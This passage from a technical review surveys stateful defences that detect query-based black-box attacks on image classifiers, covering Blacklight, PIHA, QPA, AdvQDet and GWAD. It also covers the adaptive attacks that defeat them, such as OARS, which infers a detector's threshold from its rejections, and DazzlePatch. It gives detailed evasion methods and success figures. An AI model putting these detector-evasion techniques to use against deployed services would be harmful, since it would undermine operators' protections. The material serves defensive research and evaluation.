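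Shorter searches were also harder to detect. No attack at the time could finish in ten queries, so Li and colleagues simulated a ten-query attack by taking ten evenly spaced queries from each recorded search. Blacklight detected at least 91% of these sequences for three attacks, but only 48% for the Boundary Attack and 31% for label-only NES. The simulation is crude because a real ten-query attack would choose its queries differently. An attacker can also spread a long search over many resets of the store, though they estimated that even the fastest attack would then take about three years.

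Blacklight's developers acknowledge that it would miss any future attack that doesn't send highly similar queries. The 0% success rate applies to the attacks they tested. Feng and colleagues confirmed that rate for existing attacks, including those that use query blinding, and then defeated Blacklight with a new adaptive attack in 2023.

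## The 2023 adaptive attacks: what a rejection tells the attacker

When a query collides, Blacklight withholds the classifier's verdict, but the attacker still learns from the refusal that the query was too close to a stored one. A normal reply means that it was far enough away. Feng and colleagues used this information to build an attack they named Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The "oracle" is the defence, which the attacker consults by sending queries and seeing which ones the service refuses.

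### Finding a spacing that works

An attacker must space queries widely enough to avoid collisions but closely enough to get useful answers. Earlier attackers had to guess the spacing. Query blinding alters each image by an amount chosen in advance, and Li and colleagues also used preset amounts when they tried to defeat Blacklight. In one test they raised the step size of NES more than a thousandfold. The attack no longer succeeded, and Blacklight still detected every run.

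OARS lets the attacker measure the spacing needed between queries instead of guessing it. Collisions become rarer as the spacing grows, so the attacker can use the refusals to find the smallest spacing at which most queries get through. Some queries still collide by chance, and the attacker replaces each with another random one. Feng and colleagues applied this method to the operations that most attacks combine: estimating a direction, moving the image and locating the border between two labels.

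The attacker doesn't need to know how the defence measures similarity, or even which defence the service uses. Li and colleagues had tested a better-informed attacker, who knew Blacklight's settings and altered each query just enough to stay within the permitted number of matching hashes. On CIFAR-10, these alterations exceeded the budget for changes to the image after 533 queries. OARS probably gets further because it spreads out the search's own samples, whereas that attacker kept the original search and added changes on top. The usual budget also helps OARS against Blacklight, because it allows far larger changes than an attacker needs to avoid a match.

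### Results against four defences

Feng and colleagues adapted six attacks and ran them against Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA. They tested Blacklight and PIHA on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of celebrity faces, and IIoT-SDA on malicious software. They also tested the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10, but with unadapted attacks. Each attack started from 100 inputs and could send up to 100,000 queries. The defences stayed active throughout, including while the attacker measured the spacing.

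Without adaptation, no attack succeeded against Blacklight. Query blinding substantially helped only the Square attack, which changes random squares of the image, and that attack still succeeded on at most a third of the images. The table shows the results when the attacks used OARS, with the average number of queries per success in brackets. QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump, and SurFree tries random directions to find a nearby border between labels.

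| Attack | Sees | Wrong label | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | chosen | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 100% (7,719) |
| Square | scores | any | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 96% (211) |
| QEBA | label | chosen | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 93% (8,931) |
| HopSkipJump | label | chosen | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 77% (31,512) |
| SurFree | label | any | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 98% (167) |
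| Boundary Attack | label | any | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 73% (1,974) |

PIHA and IIoT-SDA did no better. Against each of these three defences, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on every dataset used to test it. When Feng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test of Blacklight with 1,000 images, the six success rates ranged from 83% to 99%. A preliminary version of the attack for text succeeded in 78% of attempts.

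The malware result is weaker evidence than the others. The attacks change a grid of bytes freely, as if it were a picture, which can break the program, so a grid that fools the classifier may not be working malware. IIoT-SDA was also already weak, since SurFree beat it 91% of the time without any adaptation.

Feng and colleagues also tried replacing rejected queries without adjusting the spacing. With this change alone, SurFree succeeded against Blacklight on 71% to 93% of images, but NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA never did. These last three attacks estimate a direction from many closely spaced samples, so nearly all of their queries collide until the attacker finds a wider spacing.

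On ImageNet, the attacker's success also depended on whether the service returned scores or only labels. NES, which uses scores, produced the chosen wrong label every time. The two label-only attacks with the same goal succeeded on half of the images and needed about 28,000 and 38,000 queries on average. Part of that difficulty exists without any defence, but it is another reason to withhold scores. Withholding them offers much less protection against an attacker who will accept any wrong label, since SurFree also uses only labels and succeeded on 93% of the images.

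Blacklight still slows attacks down. On CIFAR-10, NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended classifier. With OARS, it needs about 1,500 against Blacklight, and the extra queries cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. Researchers have since used OARS to test newer detectors, including the one in *Query Provenance Analysis*.

### What a ban reveals

The 2019 detector bans accounts instead of rejecting queries, so an attacker who tries to measure its threshold loses accounts along the way. Chen and colleagues had considered this possibility and calculated how much an attacker could learn from each ban. The calculation uses bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Suppose the attacker sends 50 queries to fill the account's store, then sends more queries that each have a probability p of triggering the ban, and notes which one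 does. The average information is

bits per ban = [−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)] / p

Chen and colleagues found that the attacker learns the most per query when p is about 1/18. The ban then comes after an average of 18 further queries, or 68 in total, and reveals about 5.6 bits.

This works out to 0.08 bits per query. A service that rejects queries can reveal up to one bit per query, about twelve times as much, and the attacker keeps the account. Rejection therefore makes the threshold much easier for the attacker to measure.

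Chen and colleagues did not expect the leak to matter, because they assumed the attacker would use it to imitate the whole similarity encoder. OARS shows that an attacker needs little more than the distance at which collisions become rare. Seven balanced yes-or-no answers can narrow a number to less than 1% of its original range. A real attack needs more answers, because collisions are partly random and the attacker has to measure the distance separately for different operations. Even so, the 5.6 bits help an attacker much more in finding a distance than in copying a neural network.

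As a remedy, Chen and colleagues proposed delaying the ban, either at random or on a fixed schedule. For example, the operator could close a flagged account only when its total number of queries reaches a power of two, such as 64, 128 or 256. If no account sends more than 2²⁰ queries, or about a million, a ban can happen at only 21 different points, so it reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. But a flagged account can then send up to twice as many queries before it closes, so the attacker might need only half as many accounts.

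A finer schedule, with each closing point 10% later than the last, allows at most 10% more queries. The best attack of 2019 would then need 88 accounts instead of 97. However, each ban can still reveal up to 6.7 bits, more than the 5.6 bits in the original estimate. The schedule therefore hinders only an attacker who sends many more than 68 queries per account to learn more from each ban.

By 2023, attackers could beat this detector without measuring its threshold. Feng and colleagues first checked whether the service banned accounts and whether it kept a separate store for each one, then ran the six attacks unmodified and switched accounts as needed. All six succeeded at least 98% of the time. On average, Square needed 67 queries and two accounts, and SurFree needed 146 queries and three accounts. These figures include about 50 queries and one account for the initial check. An attacker who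 already knew how the service worked could usually have finished Square in fewer than 20 queries on one account, before the detector had enough stored queries to judge it.

Square and SurFree accept any wrong label, which makes their task easier than in the 2019 tests. HopSkipJump and QEBA, like the 2019 attacks, had to produce a chosen label from hard-label feedback. HopSkipJump needed 21 accounts and QEBA needed 19. The Boundary Attack had triggered 288 detections in 2019, although Chen and colleagues measured the size of the changes differently. Delaying the bans would not have helped against any of these attacks, because the attacker would have received more answers from each account.

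### Stricter thresholds, other hashes and combined detectors

Feng and colleagues then changed Blacklight to see whether it could resist OARS. They first made queries collide when they shared fewer hashes, which was roughly equivalent to lowering the limit from 25 matches to 15. The false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small pictures. At that rate, a service with a million comparable queries a day would wrongly refuse 9,000 of them instead of 2,000. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

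The stricter threshold achieved so little because the attacker measures it during the attack. When Feng and colleagues tightened it, the attack spaced its queries farther apart. They concluded that tightening the threshold makes the service worse for legitimate users before it forces the queries so far apart that the search fails. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that a detector relying only on similarity must ignore all but very close matches to avoid flagging ordinary users, which leaves room for an attacker just beyond the threshold. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* examines how far this trade-off applies to similarity detectors in general.

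Changing how Blacklight calculates its fingerprints did not help either. Feng and colleagues tried four other combinations of window size and rounding step, adjusting the threshold each time to keep the false positive rate at 0.2%. All six attacks still succeeded at least 80% of the time. When they replaced the fingerprint with a perceptual hash, NES succeeded in 99% of attempts against PHash and 96% against Facebook's PDQ. A new hash changes which queries collide, but the attacker can still detect the collisions and adjust to them.

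Combining Blacklight with PIHA worked slightly better than Blacklight alone. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 99% to 81% for NES and from 82% to 67% for HopSkipJump, but Square still succeeded 95% of the time. The attacker can treat the two detectors as one, because they only need to see whether the service answers. The combination also produces more false positives.

The operator of the 2019 detector could reduce the number of neighbours, k, to make bans come sooner. Feng and colleagues doubt this would work, because the original analysis suggests that a much smaller k would flag far more legitimate users.

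### Hiding the collision

In all these variations, the attacker can still see when a query collides. The service could instead return a random label or add noise to the scores. Feng and colleagues discussed this option but did not test it, and they expected two problems. An attacker could work out from the pattern of answers which ones are random. A random answer could also give the attacker the error they want: if they send an unaltered photograph twice and the second answer is a random wrong label, they have found a misclassified image without changing anything.

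The second problem is especially serious for a moderation endpoint whose verdict decides whether a message appears, because a random "allowed" would publish the message. The operator could instead return "breaks the policy" for every query that collides. The attacker could not easily tell that answer from a real verdict, but neither could a legitimate user whose harmless message collided. With an open rejection, the user at least knows that the service has not judged the message.

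*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of Blacklight that silently returned the second most likely label for flagged queries instead of rejecting them. The attacks had to produce a chosen wrong label within 5,000 queries. Because OARS no longer had rejections to learn from, the researchers made it treat every answer other than the chosen label as a rejection. On CIFAR-10, OARS succeeded in 50% of attempts when combined with HopSkipJump and in 1% with BAGS, an attack based on random search. Without OARS, the rates were 15% and 0%.

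Feng and colleagues had reached an 82% success rate with HopSkipJump when the attacker could see rejections. They also allowed twenty times as many queries and defined success differently, so the silent response probably explains only part of the gap.

A different attack succeeded without any visible rejections. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program, by trial and error, to adjust an attack's settings from the labels alone. Against the silent version of Blacklight, it succeeded in 78% of attempts with HopSkipJump and 98% with BAGS. But the program had to be trained first, and the limit of 5,000 queries applies to each test attack, not to the training. OARS, by contrast, can measure the threshold during a single attack. Hiding collisions therefore makes the attacker do more work in advance, which on a real service would produce many more queries for the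 operator to notice.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also trained a defence in the same way. It returns false labels for queries within a certain distance of the last suspicious one, and it adjusts that distance as queries arrive. After training against OARS, it reduced OARS's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 5% with HopSkipJump and 0% with BAGS. When the researchers trained their own attack and this defence together, the attack's highest success rates were 23% and 5%. The classifier's accuracy on legitimate queries barely changed, but those queries were ordinary test pictures with added noise. The tests also included only one attack at a time.

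### What the attacker is allowed to do

The attacker in the tests by Feng and colleagues needs neither the classifier's weights nor any knowledge of the defence, but must choose suitable ranges for each attack's settings in advance. The researchers did this partly by watching how the standard attacks behaved on undefended models, and they estimate that it takes about 1,000 queries for each dataset. The averages in the table exclude these queries, which matter most for the shortest attacks, some of which need fewer than 200.

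The attacker can also collide with stored queries any number of times without penalty, because Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA only refuse the query. OARS has to cause refusals to learn the threshold, and these would appear in the service's records. If the operator also slowed or closed accounts after repeated refusals, the attacker would have to use up accounts to measure the threshold, as with the 2019 detector. The service-wide store would still catch similar queries sent from different accounts. Feng and colleagues tested rejections and bans separately but not together. How well the combination works would depend on how hard it is to open new accounts and how often legitimate users' queries collide by accident.

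## The limit on any similarity threshold: detection against false positives

When Feng and colleagues tightened Blacklight's threshold, the service refused more legitimate queries and the attacks still mostly succeeded. That result covers only one detector, and a different measure of similarity might do better. The six researchers who built OARS studied the general question in a 2023 workshop paper, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, with Ashish Hooda as first author. They looked for an upper limit on the detection rate that any detector of the kind they describe could achieve at a given false positive rate.

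### A model with one number per image

Hooda and colleagues begin with a toy model. In its simplest form, each image is a single number x, which the feature extractor rounds to the nearest whole number. The detector flags a query that rounds to the same number as an earlier one.

Each legitimate image comes from its own bell curve, centred at a different whole number p. An image from the curve centred at 7 might have the value 7.1, for example. This is a favourable case for the operator because legitimate images are evenly spread out. A false positive occurs only when an image's value is more than 0.5 from p and so rounds to a neighbouring whole number. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, the curves have a standard deviation of about 0.16.

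The attacker starts from a legitimate image and adds normally distributed random noise δ with standard deviation β. Suppose one value is 7.1, which rounds to 7. A step of 0.2 raises it to 7.3, which also rounds to 7, so the detector matches the two queries. A step of 0.6 would instead raise it from 7.1 to 7.7, which rounds to 8, so the detector misses the match.

The limit follows from one way in which a miss can happen: x rounds to its own number p, but x + δ does not. The first part has probability 1 − α, where α is the false positive rate. For the second part, the operator's best case is an image exactly at p, since the noise then has to exceed 0.5 in one direction or the other to change the rounded value. That has probability 2 − 2Φ(0.5/β), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The chance of a miss is at least the product of the two, so

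detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) · (1 − α)

With β = 0.5, about 32% of steps exceed 0.5, so the detector can catch at most 68% of all steps at a false positive rate of 0.2%. With β = 1, it can catch at most 38%.

The false positive rate has little effect on these numbers. If the operator accepted 10% instead of 0.2%, the limit at β = 0.5 would rise only from 68% to 71%. The model fixes the width of the rounding interval, so α changes only when the spread of legitimate images around their centres changes. The formula is therefore useful for studying the attacker's step size, but it doesn't describe an operator who adjusts a threshold.

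### Several numbers per image

Real images consist of many numbers. For an image with d of them, the paper gives the limit as

detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))ᵈ · (1 − α)

The exponent appears to be in the wrong place. The detector in the model flags a query only if all d rounded numbers match, so it misses a query as soon as one of them changes. The line before this one in the proof correctly uses the chance that at least one number moves by more than 0.5. The printed expression is the chance that every number does, which is much smaller. The chance that at least one moves is 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)ᵈ, and this gives

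detection rate ≤ 1 − [1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)ᵈ] · (1 − α)

The printed limit is still valid, because it is higher than the corrected one, but it is very loose. The table compares the two limits at a false positive rate of 0.2%.

| Step size β | One number | Ten numbers, as printed | Ten numbers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95.5% | over 99.9% | 62.8% |
| 0.5 | 68.3% | over 99.9% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 38.4% | 99.2% | 0.2% |

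As the image gets larger, the printed limit rises towards 100%, while the corrected one falls towards the false positive rate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at that size the corrected limit allows 90% detection only if β is at most about 0.12, compared with 0.30 for a single number. These figures don't predict how a real detector would perform, since few would require every value to match. Blacklight requires only that more than half of its hashes match.

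### The general theorem

The second theorem drops both the rounding and the bell-curve model of legitimate images. The operator may use any extractor H that distorts distances by a limited amount:

K_L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

If K_L is 1 and K_U is 3, two images 2 apart have descriptions between 2 and 6 apart. The detector flags a query if its description is within the threshold τ of a stored one.

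The detector catches a noisy copy x + δ only if its description is within τ of the description of x. The extractor multiplies distances by at least K_L, so this can happen only if the noise δ has length τ/K_L or less. A larger τ would catch more copies, but every pair of legitimate images closer than τ/K_U would produce a false positive.

Let M be the average distance between two legitimate images. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity reaches a given value with a probability of at most its average divided by that value. The chance that two legitimate images lie farther apart than τ/K_U is therefore at most M · K_U/τ. It must also be at least 1 − α, or there would be too many false positives, so τ can be at most K_U · M/(1 − α). Putting the two steps together gives

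detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R), where R = (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α)

For bell-curve noise, this probability equals γ(d/2, R²/2β²)/Γ(d/2), where γ and Γ are the lower incomplete and the complete gamma functions.

The limit is higher when legitimate images are further apart, because the operator can use a larger threshold. It is also higher when K_U/K_L is large. An extractor with a large ratio can pull near-copies together and push unrelated images apart, as a good one should. But it could equally do the reverse, so a high limit doesn't guarantee good detection.

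The theorem places no real restriction on catching steps much smaller than the usual distance between legitimate images, because K_U can never be smaller than K_L and so R is never smaller than M. If K_U and K_L are equal, and two typical legitimate pictures of CIFAR-10 size differ by 0.25 in each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit drops abruptly from about 99.9% at β = 0.24 to about 0.1% at β = 0.26. The drop is abrupt because, with 3,072 values, the length of the noise is almost always close to β√3072. NES by default uses noise of strength 0.001, so the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that catches every query of such an attack with hardly any false positives.

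The condition on H also excludes most of the detectors described so far. The 2019 encoder reduces 3,072 values to 256 numbers, and any continuous function that does this gives some different images the same description. K_L is then zero and the limit is 100%. Hash-based extractors such as Blacklight's aren't continuous, as Hooda and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem shows what the trade-off depends on, but the evidence that the trade-off matters at realistic step sizes comes from experiments.

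### Tests on a million images

Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on a million randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and a million pictures from TinyImages, the collection of 32-by-32-pixel images from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They counted false positives on all of these images, except when testing PIHA on ImageNet, where they used 100,000 images and extrapolated. To measure detection, they added noise of four strengths to 100 images. They then varied each detector's threshold and plotted the detection and false-positive rates against each other.

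In every case, a higher detection rate came with a higher false positive rate. With stronger noise, reaching the same detection rate produced more false positives. On the small images, PIHA could reach higher detection rates than Blacklight. On ImageNet, both performed poorly once β exceeded 0.01.

Blacklight has more trouble with large photographs, possibly because it uses longer windows for them, which noise is more likely to change. By a rough calculation, noise with β = 0.01 shifts a colour value by about two levels out of 255 on average, which carries it across one of Blacklight's rounding boundaries about 4% of the time. A 20-value window, the size used for small pictures, then has a 44% chance of staying unchanged, compared with about 13% for the 50-value window used for ImageNet.

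To check the role of the extractor, the researchers also made 10,000 pairs of an image and a noisy copy, and measured the ratio of the distance between the descriptions to the distance between the images. On ImageNet, this ratio varied more for PIHA, which suggests a larger K_U/K_L, and PIHA also had the better trade-off there. This agrees with the theorem, but the test compared only two detectors, and the pairs contained no unrelated images.

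### Wider steps also cost the attacker

Hooda and colleagues estimated attack directions using different noise strengths, β, and measured how far following each direction raised the classifier's error. Larger values of β gave worse directions. This matters because no threshold would be of much use if stronger noise always helped the attacker.

The paper also gives a theorem to support this claim, but the theorem as printed fails in a simple case. For a single sample with β = 1, it gives at least a 65% chance that the estimate is within 50% of the right size, but the true chance is 48%. The measurements support the claim better than the theorem does.

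In 2019, Chen and colleagues found that a similarity threshold could catch the NES attack with few false positives. They widened the radius within which NES samples its points from 0.001 to 0.064, and the attack still worked reasonably often when allowed up to five million queries. The samples then lay 2.32 from the image on average, measured on raw pixel values. A detector that used raw pixels could set its threshold at 5.07 with a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than twice that distance, so even these widely spread queries were close enough to detect.

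Li and colleagues rely on the same gap in their analysis of Blacklight. They expect detection near 100% and false positives near zero as long as legitimate images differ far more from one another than attack queries do, and they suggest setting the threshold from the differences found in the classifier's training data. Measuring how close legitimate images come to each other doesn't establish how far apart an attacker can place queries and still succeed. OARS later showed that this distance is larger than Blacklight's developers had assumed.

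For this reason, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that researchers can measure the trade-off between detection and false positives reliably only against a properly adaptive attacker. The tests on a million images used noise of preset strengths, not a search that adjusts the spacing of its own queries. They show how many false positives come with detecting each step size, but an operator still needs to know which step size a competent attacker would choose.

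### From pairs of queries to a full query store

Both theorems concern a single comparison between two queries. A detector compares each of an attacker's queries with every earlier one in the store, including near-copies from the same attack, so the detection rate over a whole attack can exceed the limit for one pair. In the one-number model with β = 1, almost all noisy versions of 7.1 round to one of the seven whole numbers from 4 to 10. By the eighth version a collision is nearly certain, even though the limit for a single pair is 38%. The additional comparisons help less with large images, because noisy copies can take far more values and lie about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the original.

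Each legitimate query is also compared with every stored query. In the general theorem, α is the chance that two legitimate images collide. If collisions were independent, an operator with a million stored queries who wanted to flag no more than 0.2% of legitimate queries would need α to be at most about two in a billion. At such values, the factor 1/(1 − α) in the theorem is practically 1.

Measured false positive rates grow more slowly with the number of stored queries than they would if collisions were independent. Using the stricter setting of 15 matches, Li and colleagues measured a rate of 0.74% on the 10,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's test set. Feng and colleagues used a roughly equivalent setting on a million pictures and measured 0.9%. With a store a hundred times larger, independent collisions would have raised the rate to about half of all queries. The two tests weren't identical,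 but the small increase suggests that certain kinds of picture cause most of the false positives. If so, some customers would see many more of them than others.

Neither theorem covers detectors that judge a group of queries together, or that use patterns in the returned scores over time, which Lee and colleagues propose as a way to reduce false positives.

### False positives at the scale of a service

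Li and colleagues note that a model can receive millions or tens of millions of queries a day. With 10 million legitimate queries a day, Blacklight would wrongly reject 20,000 at its original false positive rate of 0.2%, and 90,000 at the 0.9% rate of the stricter threshold that Feng and colleagues tried.

Most flags would also be wrong, because attacks make up a small part of the traffic. Suppose 10,000 of the day's 10 million queries belong to attacks and the detector catches them all. At a false positive rate of 0.2%, two thirds of the flagged queries are legitimate, and at 0.9%, nine tenths are. So a flag on a single query is poor evidence against the account that sent it.

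The effect on an individual depends on how many queries they send. If each legitimate query has an independent chance r of being flagged, a user who sends n of them gets at least one flag with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At the 0.1% false positive rate that Chen and colleagues chose, the chance that a legitimate customer is flagged at least once is about 1% for 10 queries, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. A service that bans at the first flag would therefore probably close the account of a customer who sends 1,000 queries. Keeping that customer's risk at 1% would require a false positive rate of about 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

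The 63% figure assumes that flags are independent, which they are not in practice. It is probably too high for a customer whose pictures are all different, but it is far too low for one who sends frames from a video. At the rate Li and colleagues measured for Blacklight on face videos, a customer who sends 1,000 frames could expect about 17 rejections.

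## Detectors redesigned since 2023 and the attacks on them

Blacklight and PIHA flag a new query based on its closest match in the store, so OARS could evade them by keeping every query just beyond the threshold. Researchers have since looked for signs of an attack that remain when no two queries are especially close, such as how a search spreads from one query to the next or how the classifier's confidence changes during it.

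### Query Provenance Analysis

The detector in *Query Provenance Analysis* (QPA) links each new query to the most similar stored one. A typical search sends a batch of queries around one image, then another batch around the next, so its queries grow into a large connected graph. Legitimate queries mostly stay separate, and in one test 84% had no meaningful link to any other query.

QPA normally measures similarity as the share of PIHA hashes that two images have in common. It ignores weak links, using a cut-off calculated from about 1,000 legitimate images, and adds up the rest:

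anomaly score = Σ sim(qᵢ, qⱼ), over all links in the graph

OARS can weaken each link, but every further query still adds one. Suppose an attacker sends 40 queries that each share only 30% of their hashes with the closest earlier one. A detector that requires a 50% match misses them all, but their graph has 39 links of 0.3 each, for a score of 11.7. Two nearly identical holiday photographs that share 90% of their hashes score only 0.9. The limit in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* concerns single pairs of queries, so it does not apply to this score.

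A statistical test then flags graphs whose scores lie far above the average. A small neural network, trained on graphs from known attacks, checks the flagged graphs that have more than 15 queries, and the service rejects the queries in any graph the network classifies as a search. Without the network, the false positive rate rose to an average of 5.3%.

QPA's developers tested it against OARS versions of six attacks on four image datasets. The attacks' average success rate was 4.08%, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. Square and QEBA did best, with 20% and 18% on CIFAR-10, because they finished within ten queries on some images. However, QPA's neural network was trained on examples of the same six attacks, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar attacks.

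QPA's false positive rate averaged 0.04% in traffic where 1% of queries came from attacks. On video frames of faces, it was 0.23%, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight. Li and colleagues had measured only 1.74% for Blacklight on such frames after removing exact duplicates, so the size of QPA's advantage probably depends on how the testers chose the frames.

QPA keeps only the 20 most suspicious graphs in memory and moves the others to disk. It took about 2 milliseconds to process a CIFAR-10 image and 15 for an ImageNet image, faster than Blacklight on the same computer.

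The operator deletes all the graphs every 24 hours, so an attacker could stop at the first rejection and continue the next day. The developers calculated that an attack would take 333 days this way, since the average attack needs 6,721 queries and QPA detects it after about 20. But that average includes some attacks that need very many queries. SurFree needs only 167 on CIFAR-10, and QPA detects it after 45, so the same calculation gives about four days.

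### Outside tests of QPA, GWAD and AdvQDet

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested QPA and two other detectors that, according to their developers, withstood OARS.

One of these, GWAD, subtracts each query from the next, measures how closely successive differences point in the same direction, and counts how often each degree of agreement occurs. A classifier then checks whether these counts are typical of an attack.

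The other, AdvQDet, also compares pairs of images, but with a stronger feature extractor. It uses CLIP, a widely used image network, further trained to recognise near-copies altered to look different. After a collision, AdvQDet returns the label it gave to the closest stored image, so the attacker gets an old answer instead of a rejection.

When Ali and colleagues reran OARS against two detectors, it succeeded on none of 200 ImageNet photographs against AdvQDet and on 4% against QPA. AdvQDet missed only the first three queries of each attack, which left OARS almost nothing to learn from.

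GWAD, however, failed against the ordinary Square attack. When each colour value could change by up to 0.05, Square succeeded on 99.8% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and GWAD caught only 0.7% of the queries. GWAD's developers had instead limited the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. When Ali and colleagues reduced the per-value limit to 0.01, Square still succeeded on 63.8% of pictures, and nearly all of those successes also met the developers' limit.

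The choice of limit seemed to matter for QPA too. Square succeeded on 1% of photographs when the total change was limited to 0.5 or 1.0, and on 32.5% when the change to each value was limited to 0.05. An ImageNet photograph at the size used has 150,528 values, so the per-value limit allows a total change of about 19. Much of the difference may therefore come from letting the attacker change the image more.

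Ali and colleagues also designed DazzlePatch, an attack that disguises each query so that the detector treats successive queries as different pictures, while the answers still guide the search. They compared it with a strengthened version of Square on the 200 photographs, allowing 700 steps per run. If a run failed, they started again with new random choices and an empty query store, as an attacker could after the operator resets the store. Once progress slowed, they raised the limit on the change to each value from 0.05 to 0.07 and then 0.09.

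| Detector | Attack | Queries caught, first run | Success, first run | Success after repeated runs at 0.05 | Final success, limit up to 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA | Square | 17.2% | 59.5% | 67.5% (5 runs) | 96.0% (15 runs) |
| QPA | DazzlePatch | 2.6% | 34.5% | 54.5% (5 runs) | 87.5% (15 runs) |
| AdvQDet | Square | 99.7% | 14.0% | 24.5% (10 runs) | 49.0% (22 runs) |
| AdvQDet | DazzlePatch | 40.6% | 21.0% | 39.0% (10 runs) | 75.5% (22 runs) |
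| AdvQDet with random cropping | DazzlePatch | 55.9% | 11.0% | 21.5% (10 runs) | 49.0% (22 runs) |

The QPA results undermine the estimate of 333 days, because both attacks succeeded on at least a third of the photographs without waiting for a reset. AdvQDet resisted the attacks better. Its developers had used a limit of 0.05, so the 39% is a fairer measure of its weakness than the 75.5%.

For the last row, Ali and colleagues added random resized cropping, in which the service cuts a random section from each image and enlarges it to full size. This tends to cut away DazzlePatch's disguise, and it reduced the final success rate from 75.5% to 49.0%. The paper describes this as a reduction of up to 26.5%, meaning percentage points; the number of successes fell by about 35%. At the original limit, after ten runs, the reduction was 17.5 points.

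An attacker can recover some of that loss by sending more queries. With up to 5,000 queries and other adjustments, DazzlePatch's success rate in a single run against the cropped version rose from 11% to 17%. Cropping can also remove the part of a legitimate photograph that the classifier needs, so an operator would have to check how cropping affects accuracy.

AdvQDet's false positives are a more serious obstacle for some services. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, 99.5% of pictures of one speed-limit sign collided with pictures of other signs. Raising the threshold to 0.95 only reduced this to 72.6%. Among ImageNet photographs, Ali and colleagues found a rate of 58% for great white sharks but 6% for lemons. AdvQDet returns the stored label after a collision, so the user would receive the label for someone else's picture. AdvQDet needs about 95 gigabytes to store 100 million queries, or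 just under 1 kilobyte each, compared with 1.6 kilobytes for a Blacklight fingerprint.

### Patterns over time in the classifier's answers

Lee and colleagues use a looser similarity check than Blacklight's and then remove false positives using the classifier's confidence scores. The check hashes windows of rounded values, as Blacklight does, but rounds in steps of 80 instead of 50, so larger changes leave the hashes the same. It occasionally rounds a value up at random, which makes the threshold harder to measure.

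Groups of at least 15 similar queries go to the second phase. This takes the label of the first query and follows the classifier's confidence in that label through the group. In a search, each query depends on earlier answers, so the confidence tends to drift. In stills from a fixed camera, it should vary without a pattern. The detector checks for a pattern with the Ljung–Box test:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ rₖ² / (n − k), summed over k from 1 to h

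Here n is the number of queries, rₖ is the correlation between scores k places apart, and h is the largest gap considered. With 15 queries and h = 1, a correlation of 0.6 gives Q ≈ 6.6, which unrelated scores would reach about 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives Q ≈ 0.7, which unrelated scores would reach about 39% of the time. The detector flags a group if this probability is below 2.5%. The operator has to record the scores but does not have to return them to users.

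On each of two image sets, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 harmless ones, which included successive camera stills and noisy copies of a single image. Blacklight flagged almost all the camera sequences. The tests did not include NES, which chooses a whole batch of noisy copies before using any of the classifier's answers. Within a batch, the scores for its queries may look much like those for the harmless noisy copies. A customer who gradually brightens a photograph could also produce a drift without attacking the classifier.

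Lee and colleagues report an average false positive rate of 6% on ImageNet in mixed traffic, but this is not comparable with QPA's 0.04% because they define the rate there as the share of flagged queries that were legitimate. If the detector caught 50 attack queries among 7,000 legitimate ones and wrongly flagged three, those three would make up about 6% of all flags but only 0.04% of the legitimate queries.

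They tested OARS against the first phase alone, using two attacks and 20 images from each set. No attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but with only 20 images, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. OARS also never succeeded against Blacklight in their CIFAR-10 test, although Feng and colleagues had reached 82% and 98% with the same two attacks, so their version of OARS was probably weaker there. Better evidence comes from how far apart OARS had to space its queries to avoid collisions on CIFAR-10, which took about twice as much noise against the new detector as against Blacklight.

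The detector needs little time or storage. It processed about 30,000 ImageNet queries in 2.5 minutes, or 5 milliseconds each, and stored about 25 megabytes of data. It detected searches after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Like QPA, it cannot stop a search that ends within ten queries, because it does not yet have a sequence to analyze.

### Attacks and defences that learn from each other

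A detector's results depend heavily on whether the attack can adjust to it. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues measured this by training an attack and a defence in turn. They hold one side fixed while the other improves against it by trial and error, then freeze the improved side and train its opponent. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 over 100 attempts of up to 5,000 queries each.

| Attack | Defence | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
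|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | None | 5% | 100% |
| Trained | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard settings | Fixed threshold | 0% | 7% |
| Trained against this defence | Fixed threshold | 93% | 85% |
| Standard settings | Trained | 0% | 0% |
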